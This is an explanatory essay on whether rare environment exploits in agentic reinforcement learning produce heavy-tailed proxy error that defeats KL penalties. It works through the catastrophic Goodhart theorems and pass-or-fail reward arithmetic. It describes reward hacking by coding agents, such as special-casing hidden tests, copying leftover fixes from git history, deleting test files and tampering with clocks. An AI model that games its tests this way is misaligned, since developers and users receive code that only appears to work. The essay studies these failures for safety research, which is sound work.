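# Whether rare environment exploits in agentic reinforcement learning behave like heavy-tailed proxy error

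## What are environment exploits, and what is a KL penalty supposed to do about them?

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system makes attempts, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, and increasingly to models that work as agents, which run commands, read the output and continue for many steps. The reward is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. For example, a program can pass its tests and still not work, and a model sometimes learns during training to score well this way. An environment exploit is a way of earning reward through a flaw in the tests, the grader or the sandbox (the sealed-off computer the agent works in) without doing the task. Most of the literature classifies such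 behaviour as "reward hacking".

The usual defence is a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from where it started training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this defence can fail completely when the errors in the reward have a heavy-tailed distribution. It is not obvious that coding agents' exploits produce errors of this kind, and the word "rare" contributes a lot to the confusion.

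### One repair task, three ways to pass it

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes how developers build tasks in which an agent repairs a software repository. They find a public project with a reported bug that was later fixed, restore the version from before the fix, and give it to the agent with the bug report. They withhold a set of tests that fail on this version and pass on the repaired code. When the agent finishes, a program runs the hidden tests and gives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. Training on rewards from such automatic checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

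A trajectory is one complete attempt. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) represents it as an alternating sequence of model actions and environment responses. Training adjusts the model only on the actions, since the model did not write the responses.

Suppose the bug is in a function that counts the days between two dates and miscounts whenever a 29 February falls between them. The bug report quotes two pairs of dates that give wrong answers, and the hidden tests check only those two pairs. An honest agent finds the error in the leap-year rule and corrects it. Another agent adds two lines that return the right number for the two quoted pairs and leaves the bug in place. A third finds the real fix in the project's version history, where the developers forgot to remove it, and pastes it in.

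All three pass. The proxy reward U is the score that training maximises, and the true utility V is how well the attempt does what the designers wanted. The difference between them is the proxy error X, so U = V + X.

| Attempt | U | V | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest fix | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Special-cased fix | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fix copied from leftover history | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
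| Correct fix that the tests wrongly reject | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Setting V = 0 for the copied fix is a debatable choice. The developers set the task to train a model that can repair code, and the next customer's repository will not contain later versions to copy from. But the copied code works, and it would satisfy a company that only wanted its date function fixed. Gui counts it as an exploit when an agent seeks out information from after the snapshot or information that encodes the answer. Under that definition, an agent is still honest if a routine history command happens to show later versions, or if it remembers the fix from text it saw in training. A different definition would change X even if the code and the reward stayed the same, so published exploit rates depend on how exploits are defined.

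Theorists often leave out wrongly rejected fixes by assuming that the checker accepts every correct answer, so that X can only be 0 or 1. Both *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) and *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) make this assumption. Moya and colleagues divide the accepted attempts into correct ones and exploits and point out that the expected reward depends only on their total. A model that solves 30% of its tasks correctly and exploits another 10% has an average reward of 0.4, as does a model that solves 10% and exploits 30%. The exploit share, the fraction of rewarded attempts that are not correct, is 25% for the first model and 75% for the second.

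### Where the flaw sits

The special-cased fix and the copied fix have the same X, but developers would have to repair different things to prevent them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about machine-learning systems behaving unexpectedly, sorts exploits by whether the reward is flawed or the environment has too few constraints. One of its examples of a flawed reward comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, where researchers trained an agent on the game's score, expecting it to learn to race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it averaged about 20% more points than human players without finishing the course. The game didn't malfunction, but its score didn't measure racing, just as two pairs of dates don't measure whether a calendar works. The remedy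 is a better score for the game and more dates for the calendar.

The fix can be copied even if the tests are flawless, because of how Git, the version-control software behind most such projects, stores its history. Resetting a project to an earlier version only moves a pointer. The later versions, including the bug fix, stay on the disk until a clean-up deletes them. Extra tests don't help because the copied code is correct, so the developers have to clear out the history.

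One project can have both problems. In a set of training battles based on the video game StarCraft II, the designers rewarded agents for damaging the enemy's shields. Some enemy units regrow their shields, so the agents kept letting them recover and then shooting them down again. Dharna and colleagues report that after the designers closed that loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator. They also concede that the boundary is fuzzy, and coding agents readily provide borderline cases. If an agent deletes the test file and a missing file counts as a pass, one can blame either the scoring rule for counting it or the sandbox for allowing the deletion.

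### Measuring how far a model has moved

A language model does not have one answer to a task. It gives some probability to every trajectory it could produce, and "policy" is the name for the model seen as that probability distribution. The reference policy is the model as it stood before the current round of training. The KL divergence of the trained policy π from the reference policy π₀ is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

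where the sum runs over every possible attempt y. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat.

An example with two outcomes shows how the KL divergence behaves. Suppose the reference policy special-cases the date function in 1% of its attempts, which is the exploit's base rate, and does something else in the other 99%. If training raises the exploit rate to 50%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99), which is 1.96 − 0.34, or about 1.61 nats. Doubling the rate from 1% to 2% gives a divergence of only 0.004 nats, while raising it to 100% gives ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

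KL divergence penalizes a policy much less for dropping a rare behavior than for adopting one the reference policy never shows. Reducing the exploit's probability from 1% to zero adds only 0.01 nats, whereas doing something to which the reference policy gives zero probability makes the divergence infinite.

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

the expected proxy reward minus a charge for the distance travelled. The KL coefficient β sets the price of a nat in units of reward. In the two-outcome example, if the exploit earns 1 and everything else earns 0, going from 1% to 50% adds 0.49 to the expected reward. At β = 0.1 the move costs 0.16 and is well worth making. At β = 1 it costs 1.61 and is not. Many implementations work token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one): as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the reward usually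 arrives at the end of the text, while the charge for divergence falls on each token along the way.

### Why designers expected it to help

The early work on language models took its reward from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of several texts people would prefer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave several reasons for adding a KL term, one of which was to keep the policy near "the range where r is valid", where r is the learned reward. They either fixed β in advance or adjusted it during training to keep the divergence near a target.

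*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives much the same rationale. It also reports how people judged summaries from models trained at different values of β against reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this rise and fall systematically. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and plotted its score, which they treated as the true score, against the KL divergence. In their setup, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though they cautioned that this could depend on their training settings.

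The original argument for a KL penalty relies on the reward model being more accurate near the reference policy. Developers train the reward model on texts from that policy or something close to it, so its errors should be small nearby and may be very large far away. But staying close to the reference policy doesn't make a test suite more accurate. A suite with only two pairs of dates checks the reference policy's code as poorly as any other code. The penalty can still keep an exploit about as uncommon as it was before training, but that helps only if the exploit was rare then.

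*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL regularisation "a last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a bad reward can do without correcting the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. The paper says that the penalty slows training and may not improve results. Li and colleagues also describe RLVR as often running with little or no KL term. For those training runs, the effect of a KL penalty on exploits is hypothetical, but it is still useful to consider when deciding whether to restore the penalty.

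### Two things that "rare" can mean

People who call an exploit rare may mean that the reference policy hardly ever produces it, or that its reward is extremely high. The special-cased date function could be rare in the first sense, with a base rate of, say, one in a million, but it gets a reward of 1, the same as every genuine fix.

Whether errors are heavy-tailed depends on how quickly their probability falls as their size grows. A quantity is light-tailed if its extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast. Adult height is an example, since plenty of people are 10% taller than average but nobody is three times as tall. Wealth is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential, and many people have a thousand times the average fortune. Under the definition that Kwa and colleagues use, a quantity is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · F̄(x) grows without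 limit as x increases, for every positive t, where F̄(x) is the probability of a value above x.

Large values quickly become much rarer under a light tail than under a heavy one. Suppose the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x) under a light tail and 1/x² under a heavy tail. The chance of a value above 10 is then about 1 in 22,000 under the light tail and 1 in 100 under the heavy one. For a value above 100, the chances are roughly 4 in 10^44 and 1 in 10,000. This is why Kwa and colleagues write that extremely high values "are not very rare" under a heavy tail, and that a policy therefore incurs little KL penalty for making them more frequent. Enormous errors are more common under a heavy tail than one would expect, which is almost the reverse of what "rare exploit" suggests.

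Rarity alone does not make an exploit's error heavy-tailed, because every bounded quantity is light-tailed. If the hidden tests give a reward of at most 1, the probability of an error above 1 is zero, and making the exploit a thousand times less likely does not change that.

One very large score doesn't show whether a distribution is heavy-tailed either. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog version of the theorem, notes that agents often exploit physics simulators to produce values thousands of times greater than normal, and says that this implies a heavy-tailed distribution. Such values make a heavy tail plausible, but a value of 5,000 that occurs with probability e^(−5,000) is also consistent with an exponential tail, which is light. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often errors of each size occur. Also, a model with a limited text length has finitely many possible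 outputs, so its reward always has a maximum and, strictly speaking, can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range they cover.

How large X can get depends on how the developers score the work. With a pass-or-fail reward, the repaired date function earns 1 or 0. Developers may instead have an LLM judge, a language model that grades attempts, often against a written list of criteria, award the repair up to 10 points. That reward is also capped, but an agent can mislead the judge a little or a lot. Or they may ask for a faster function and set the reward by the speed-up, with no cap, in which case an agent that tampers with the clock might score 10 or 10 million. The question is whether exploits under any of these three rewards produce the heavy-tailed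 errors that defeat a KL penalty and, where they do not, whether the penalty stops the exploits.

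## What does the catastrophic Goodhart theorem prove, and on what conditions?

The result that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart rests on several theorems, the first of which is about probability distributions in general. Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean, any target M, however high, and any positive limit ε, however small, there is a distribution P with a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε. If Q is the distribution of rewards under the reference policy, a policy with reward distribution P would earn a very high average reward and incur almost no KL penalty.

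### Making extreme rewards slightly more common

The proof constructs P. Pick a high threshold t and a constant c smaller than t, and write F̄(t) for the probability that a draw from Q exceeds t. P raises that probability to c/t and shrinks the probability of everything below t to make room. Within each of the two parts, the relative odds stay as they were. The mean then rises by

(c/t − F̄(t)) × (average above t − average below t),

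which is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Shift the rewards so that Q has a mean of zero. The average above t is then more than t and the average below t is less than zero, so the distance exceeds t and the gain exceeds c − t·F̄(t). The subtracted term vanishes as t grows, because Q has a finite mean, and the gain ends up at c or more.

The divergence is

KL(P ‖ Q) = (c/t) · ln( (c/t) / F̄(t) ) + (1 − c/t) · ln( (1 − c/t) / (1 − F̄(t)) ).

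The second term goes to zero because both probabilities in it approach 1. The first term is at most c · ln(1/F̄(t)) / t. Under a heavy tail, ln(1/F̄(t)) eventually falls below any fixed positive multiple of t, however small, so the first term also goes to zero.

Suppose the reference policy's chance of a reward above t is 1/t², which is a Pareto tail, and let c = 10. The reference policy gets a reward above 1,000 once in a million attempts, and the new policy does so once in a hundred. Rewards above t average 2t, so the mean rises by about 0.01 × 2,000 = 20, and the divergence is about 0.08 nats. If the threshold is 1,000,000 instead, the new policy passes it once in 100,000 attempts and the reference policy once in a trillion. The gain is still about 20, but the divergence drops to 0.00015 nats. Raising c to 1,000 at this threshold increases the gain to 2,000, with a divergence of 0.02 nats.

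The same construction works out very differently under thinner tails.

| Chance of a reward above t | Gain in mean reward (c = 10) | KL at t = 1,000 | KL at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | about 20 | 0.08 nats | 0.00015 nats |
| e^(−√t) | 10 to 11 | 0.26 nats | 0.0099 nats |
| e^(−t) | about 10 | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
| e^(−t²/2) | about 10 | 5,000 nats | 5 million nats |

With the exponential tail in the third row, going further out doesn't help, because the rewards become rarer exactly as fast as they grow. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades tails on the scale used in the last three rows. The tail is roughly e^(−t^θ), so θ = 2 is as thin as a normal distribution, θ = 1 is exponential and anything below 1 is heavy.

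The paper also gives an example procedure that doesn't require knowing where the extreme rewards lie. It draws n samples, then keeps the one with the highest reward with probability 1/ln n and a random one otherwise. The divergence stays at about 1 nat or less for any n, but when the reward has the tail e^(−√t), the average reward grows in proportion to ln n.

Risk managers met the same problem earlier. A bank that distrusts its model of losses may look for the highest expected loss among all models within some KL divergence of its own. *What's in a ball?* (2015) points out that this worst case can be infinite, which makes the exercise useless, and *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (2025) includes a lemma to the same effect. Training searches for the highest expected reward among policies near the reference policy, much as the bank searches for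 the highest expected loss among models near its own.

### Comparing reward with the logarithm of rarity

The proof also gives a practical test for heavy tails. If rewards above t occur once in N attempts, their log rarity is ln N, or ln(1/F̄(t)), the quantity that determined the KL penalty above. A tail is heavy when the ratio of reward to log rarity, t / ln(1/F̄(t)), increases without limit. Under the Pareto tail, raising the reward from 1,000 to 1,000,000 only doubles its log rarity, from 13.8 to 27.6. Under the exponential tail, log rarity grows in proportion to reward.

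One can apply this to exploits without estimating a whole distribution. Kwa and colleagues note that if a policy produces some output in a small fraction α of its attempts, and the output's base rate q is much smaller than α, the KL divergence is about α · ln(α/q). Using an exploit with a base rate of one in a million in 1% of attempts therefore adds about 0.09 nats. Using one with a base rate of one in a trillion equally often adds about 0.23 nats, or 2.5 times as much. If the rarer exploit earns at most twice the reward, a policy under a KL penalty does better with the more common one. If it earns a thousand times the reward, its rarity hardly matters. For the errors to be heavy-tailed, ever rarer exploits must keep yielding more reward per nat.

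### Light tails put a price on every gain

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, where Q is light-tailed. A limit on the KL divergence then also limits the mean, and the possible gain in the mean shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

The cheapest way to raise a mean is exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each reward x by e^(x/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The same formula gives the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β:

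π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of e^(U/β) under the reference policy. If the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β. There is then no best policy, because for any candidate another one scores higher after paying its penalty.

Exponential tails are the borderline case. Tilting an exponential distribution of mean 1 with β = 1.1 produces an exponential distribution of mean 11, so the gain is 10 and the divergence is 7.6 nats, somewhat less than the 10 nats in the table. If β is 1 or less, Z is infinite here too, and the policy can increase its penalised score without limit, although its divergence also grows without limit. Developers can prevent this by raising β above 1, but no value of β is high enough to prevent it under a heavy tail.

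The difference is large even when the KL divergence is small. The 0.08 nats that gave a gain of 20 under the Pareto tail can raise the mean of the exponential distribution by at most 0.46, and 0.00015 nats can raise it by at most 0.017. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that if the reward's tails are at least as thin as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most σ · √(2 · KL), whatever the training algorithm. With σ = 1, a gain of 10 requires at least 50 nats.

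Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced the bound with an equation for the best policy's gain, β · ( KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*) ). In the exponential example, the gain is 1.1 × (7.6 + 1.5), or 10. They write that the equation places no restrictions on the reward's distribution, but it applies only where a best policy exists, and none exists when the reward has heavy tails.

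### From reward distributions to agents

Developers train a policy and get whatever reward distribution results, so Theorem 1 matters to them only if some policy produces the distribution P. Theorem 3 proves that one does if every action leads to exactly one next state and the reward depends only on the final state. A model that writes text and runs no tools meets both conditions, because each action appends a token and the final state is the complete text.

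The proof multiplies each trajectory's probability by one factor if its reward is above t and by another if it is below. Trajectories with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so the divergence between the new and old trajectory distributions equals that between the new and old reward distributions, which is small by Theorem 1. The new policy chooses each token with the probability that it follows the preceding text under the reweighted distribution.

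Agents with tools don't always meet the conditions. The requirement about the final state is the easier one to meet, provided the "state" includes the files in the sandbox as well as the transcript, since hidden tests only examine the repository the agent leaves behind. Deterministic transitions are harder to guarantee. A command run twice in a frozen sandbox usually prints the same thing, but timings vary, network requests fail, and a simulated customer may give a different answer each time.

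This randomness matters because a policy can change only the probabilities of its own actions. If a faulty clock reports speed-ups at random, with a Pareto tail, regardless of what code the agent submits, the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, but every policy earns the same reward on average. Theorem 3's conclusion is therefore false in this environment. The situation is different if the agent can tamper with the clock, because it can choose to tamper more often.

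One way to extend the argument to random environments is to reweight plans instead of trajectories, where a plan fixes what the agent will do after every possible tool output. This works if the plans' rewards, averaged over the environment's randomness, are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, because the divergence between the resulting trajectory distributions can't exceed the divergence between the plan distributions. For agents, the heavy tail therefore has to come from what they do, and a noisy grader that occasionally gives huge scores is not enough.

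### What happens to true utility

Corollary 1 combines Theorems 2 and 3 for the case where true utility V is light-tailed and the error X makes the proxy reward U heavy-tailed. Theorem 3 shows that there are policies whose average U goes to infinity as their divergence goes to zero. Theorem 2, applied to V, shows that their average V stays close to its starting value. Neither step requires any assumption about how X and V are related.

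In the Pareto example with t = 1,000,000, the new policy behaves differently from the reference policy in only about one attempt in 100,000. If V lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most 0.00001, while the average of U rises by 20.

The 2023 blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* introduced the term "catastrophic Goodhart". A reader objected that "catastrophic" is too strong a word for ending up where one began. The authors replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses one skill while learning another. They added that no improvement over the base model would still be a bad outcome for a company that relies on this training to align it.

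The corollary does need the utility V to be light-tailed. If utility and error are both heavy-tailed, a policy can make either enormous errors or enormous successes more common with almost no KL penalty. When a reader asked about this case, Kwa answered that "it could be anything", and that any conclusion would require an assumption about the joint distribution of utility and error, as well as a different model of how training selects policies. Kwa guessed that errors would have the heavier tail in practice.

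### When a flawed reward is good enough

Theorems 4 to 6 include conditions under which optimising an imperfect reward succeeds, and all three assume that X and V are independent. In Theorem 4, if X and V are both light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the average V of the best policy under a KL penalty goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The formal statement of Theorem 4 leaves out independence, but Kwa and colleagues list it as a requirement in their discussion.

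The result follows almost immediately from the independence of X and V. The tilting factor e^((X+V)/β) splits into e^(X/β) · e^(V/β), so the best policy changes the distribution of V exactly as it would if the reward were V alone. The error's only effect is to add divergence that doesn't increase V. If X and V are both standard normal and β = 0.5, for example, the mean of each rises by 2 and the policy moves 4 nats, half of them from the change in X. The tails must be thinner than every exponential, because with an exponential tail no best policy exists once β is small enough, and the limit in the theorem is undefined.

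Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a cruder kind of optimisation, which discards every attempt that scores below t and then raises t. Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. It requires the error X to be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed and means roughly that when the sum of two draws is huge, one draw accounts for nearly all of it. It also requires V to have a finite mean and a tail thinner than that of X by more than a factor of t. Under these conditions, the average V of the surviving attempts returns to the average V of all attempts as t rises. Theorem 6 covers errors whose tail is so thin that F̄(t+1)/F̄(t) goes to zero, as it does for a normal distribution. If V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the survivors' average V then goes to infinity.

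*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the contrast through the likely makeup of a very high score. Suppose error X and quality V must sum to 100. If both are standard normal, the probability of getting all 100 from one of them is about e^(−5,000), while the probability of getting 50 from each is about e^(−2,500). Most high scorers are therefore about half quality and half error. If the probabilities instead fall like e^(−√x), a single source has a probability of about e^(−10) and an even split about e^(−14). A high scorer is then nearly all quality or nearly all error, and as the threshold rises, the source with the heavier tail becomes the likelier one. With exponential tails, a single source and an even split are equally rare.

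This also explains why mild optimisation can help before strong optimisation fails. In one of the post's examples, errors fall off like e^(−2√x) and quality like e^(−v^0.8). Scores up to about 10 are more likely to come from quality, and higher scores are more likely to come from error. The average V of the selected attempts therefore rises at first and then falls back. Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation that drew up to 65,536 samples and kept the one with the highest U. With normal errors, V kept rising. In five of six cases with heavy-tailed errors (lognormal or Student-t), V rose and then began to decline after roughly 100 to 1,000 samples.

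### Why independence is a poor assumption for exploits

Independence clearly fails for the three date-function repairs, since the error is 1 exactly where the true utility is 0. A reader's review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected more broadly that people usually worry about proxies because they stop working in unfamiliar situations, which is unlike independent noise. For example, smiling faces indicate happy people only as long as most of the faces belong to people.

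*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a technical appendix to the post, proves that if X and V are independent, selecting for a high score never gives a lower average V than choosing at random. This is because, for any fixed error X, requiring a higher score can only favour higher values of V.

Without independence, selection can do harm even if the score is right on average. Suppose half of an agent's repairs work and receive exactly the score they deserve. The other half are broken, and the grader scores them 1,000 points too high or too low with equal probability. The errors average zero in both groups and are light-tailed because they are bounded, but every repair that scores above 500 is broken.

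Kwa and colleagues give a subtler counterexample. The true utility V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An attempt can score 10 by having a true utility of 10, which happens less than once in 10^23 draws, or by having a true utility near 1 and an error of about 9. An error that large occurs about three times in a million, so nearly all attempts that score 10 are of the second kind. The paper gives the limit of the average V as 0 as the required score rises, but the limit is 1, because among attempts with errors, those with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. With either limit, the average V stops improving. It would grow without limit if the error were normal with variance 4 for every attempt, so scoring the best attempts more accurately makes the outcome worse.

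El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, and distinguished optimisation that is merely useless from optimisation that does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then dropped the independence assumption in two particular cases. The first has V and X jointly normal. Write a and b for their variances and k for their covariance. As the threshold m rises, the average V of the selected attempts approaches

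m · (a + k) / (a + b + 2k).

They conclude that V keeps rising if its variance is larger than the error's. Otherwise, V can fall even when both tails are light. With a = 1, b = 9 and k = −2, for example, the factor in the formula is −1/6, so V falls by one point for every six-point rise in proxy reward.

In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when V is small. Selection then drives V to zero, its lowest possible value, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. At a threshold of t = 100, making the error's tail thinner by a factor of √t reduces the average V from about 0.001 to 0.0001. This shows that a lighter tail is not always safer, although the result depends on the particular link assumed between error and utility.

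Dependence between error and utility may also explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall under heavy optimisation, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to be light-tailed. Theorem 4 would rule out such a fall if light-tailed errors were independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent, and that some outputs earn inflated scores through features that make them worse.

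### Whether training finds the bad policies

These results concern which policies exist. Kwa and colleagues describe the dangerous ones as "just one family of high-performing policies", because a heavy-tailed reward has no unique best policy. They think a policy trained with a fixed β is more likely to increase its reward and its divergence together, which might allow V to increase too.

They are more pessimistic about training runs that hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did by adjusting β. Any divergence used on exploits is then unavailable for improving genuine quality. Suppose the target is 1 nat, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the independent error has the Pareto tail from before, and the most extreme exploits within reach are those above 1,000,000 points, which average 2,000,000. Using the whole nat on these exploits makes them about 4% of attempts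 and adds 85,000 points to the average reward. Using half of it on quality instead would raise V by 1 and reduce the gain from exploits by about 41,000 points.

The policy still has to discover the exploits. Under that Pareto tail, a reward above 1,000,000 turns up once in a trillion attempts, which is too rare to sample by luck, so training would have to reach it through smaller, more common exploits. Kwa and colleagues built a case in which such a path exists. They trained a language model with one billion parameters, treated a reward model's score as the true utility, and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later it wrote little except "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. The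 experiment shows that ordinary training can find a heavy-tailed error when a smooth path leads to it. It doesn't show how common such errors are, because the experimenters added this one themselves, and they caution that other training settings, such as clipping the reward, would have prevented the outcome.

The paper acknowledges that the theorem's conclusion cannot hold when the reward is bounded. It also warns that bounding the reward can create a new error if true utility is heavy-tailed. For instance, a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

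Because real rewards always have a maximum, the divergence needed for a given gain can't fall all the way to zero, and how low it can go depends on that maximum. If the Pareto rewards stop at 1,000, a gain of 10 requires at least about 0.08 nats. If they stop at 1,000,000, it requires about 0.00015 nats, too little for any practical penalty to have a noticeable effect. If they stop at 1, no policy can gain 10.

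## What does a KL penalty do to a rare exploit when the reward is only pass or fail?

A pass-or-fail reward never exceeds 1, so the unbounded gains of Theorem 1 cannot occur. The KL penalty can still fail to prevent an exploit, depending on the exploit's base rate, the reward it earns and the coefficient β.

### How much reward a nat can buy

When a policy changes, its expected reward on a scale from 0 to 1 can rise by no more than the total variation distance between the old policy and the new one. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any one set of attempts. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits it:

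gain in expected reward ≤ √(KL / 2).

With the Pareto-tailed reward, a KL divergence of 0.00015 nats was enough to raise the average reward by about 20. With a pass-or-fail reward, the same divergence can raise it by at most 0.009, and 0.08 nats can raise it by at most 0.2.

Pinsker's bound is close to exact for a task that the reference policy passes half the time. Raising the pass rate from 50% to 55% requires a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, and the bound at that divergence is a gain of 5 percentage points. For rare behaviour, the bound is far too loose. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the smallest divergence needed to reach a given pass rate is exactly the two-outcome divergence from the date-function example, with the reference policy's pass rate A as the base rate.

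Suppose a repair task is so hard that the only way to pass is an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁵, or one attempt in 100,000.

| Exploit rate after training | Cheapest KL divergence | Pinsker's limit on the gain at that divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 nats | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.06 nats | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0.83 nats | 0.64 |
| 50% | 5.1 nats | no limit below 1 |
| 100% | 11.5 nats | no limit below 1 |

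The last figure is ln(1/A), the most divergence a policy needs to pass every time. A policy that earns even half of the available reward through this exploit has a divergence of at least 5 nats, which is far from negligible. But learning a correct solution with the same base rate requires exactly as much divergence, so divergence isn't a good way to detect exploits.

### The best policy under the penalty

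The formula for the best policy appeared earlier without a proof, and the proof is short. The objective is the average, over the policy's attempts, of U(y) − β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). Since U equals β · ln(e^(U/β)), the two parts combine into

−β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / (π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β)) ).

Dividing π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β) by its sum Z turns it into a probability distribution, π*. The objective then becomes

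β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest at π = π*.

With a pass-or-fail reward, e^(U/β) is e^(1/β) for an accepted attempt and 1 for a rejected one. The best policy therefore multiplies the odds of acceptance by e^(1/β), and it passes with probability

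A · e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A · e^(1/β)).

At β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, which raises the exploit rate on the hard repair from one attempt in 100,000 to 18% of attempts. At β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million and the exploit rate is 99.98%. At β = 0.2, the rate would be 0.15%. Because the coefficient is in an exponent, the penalty goes from nearly stopping this exploit to having no visible effect on it within a fairly narrow range of β.

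The same KL coefficient β has very different effects on different tasks. Dymetman calculates that a policy passes 90% of the time at β = 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, and at β = 0.45 if the reference policy passes half the time. Dymetman therefore finds a target pass rate easier to interpret than β. Developers could choose a target, estimate the reference policy's pass rate from a batch of samples, and calculate β from the two. This makes sense if the checks are sound, but on the hard repair, a 90% target gives β = 0.073 and a policy that exploits the tests in 90% of its attempts.

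### When an exploit takes over

The same reasoning works for rewards that are not simply 0 or 1. Suppose an exploit has base rate q and earns Δ more than everything else the policy might do. Under the best policy, the odds of the exploit against everything else are

q / (1 − q) · e^(Δ/β).

The exploit takes over, meaning that it makes up more than half of all attempts, when these odds exceed 1. For small q, that happens when

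Δ > β · ln(1/q).

The right-hand side is the KL penalty for performing the exploit every time. For the exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁵, this threshold is 1.15 at β = 0.1 and 0.58 at β = 0.05. The reward for a pass is 1, which is between these two values.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of this condition for any two outputs and tests it on a toy problem. The reference policy favoured an output with reward 0.75 over one with reward 1, by 1.9 in log probability. Under the condition, the best policy should switch to favouring the higher-reward output when β falls below 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the switch occurred between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

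Here q is the total probability of every trajectory that performs the exploit. A particular 20,000-token transcript may have an extremely small probability, but q includes all the slightly different ways an agent can look up the fix in the project's history. Δ and β are in the same units. If a developer replaces a pass-or-fail reward with a score out of 10 and leaves β at 0.1, an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁵ needs an advantage of only 1.15 points out of 10.

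If the policy has honest ways to earn reward, the exploit's advantage Δ is smaller. It should be measured against the "soft" value of everything else, β · ln(Σ π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β)), where the sum leaves out the exploit. If the reference policy solves a task honestly 20% of the time, this value is 0.92 at β = 0.05. Δ is then 0.08, well short of the 0.58 the exploit needs.

The takeover condition also connects capped rewards with the heavy-tailed ones in the theorem. Dividing both sides by ln(1/q) gives

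Δ / ln(1/q) > β,

where the left-hand side is the exploit's reward per unit of log rarity. With a pass-or-fail reward, this ratio is at most 0.087 for an exploit with a base rate of 10⁻⁵, 0.043 at 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.022 at 10⁻²⁰. It falls as exploits get rarer, so a coefficient that keeps one exploit in the minority does the same to every rarer one. Under the Pareto tail the ratio goes the other way. It is about 72 for exploits that earn 1,000 points and 36,000 for those that earn a million, and a developer who raises β to 100 to deal with the former has done nothing about the latter.

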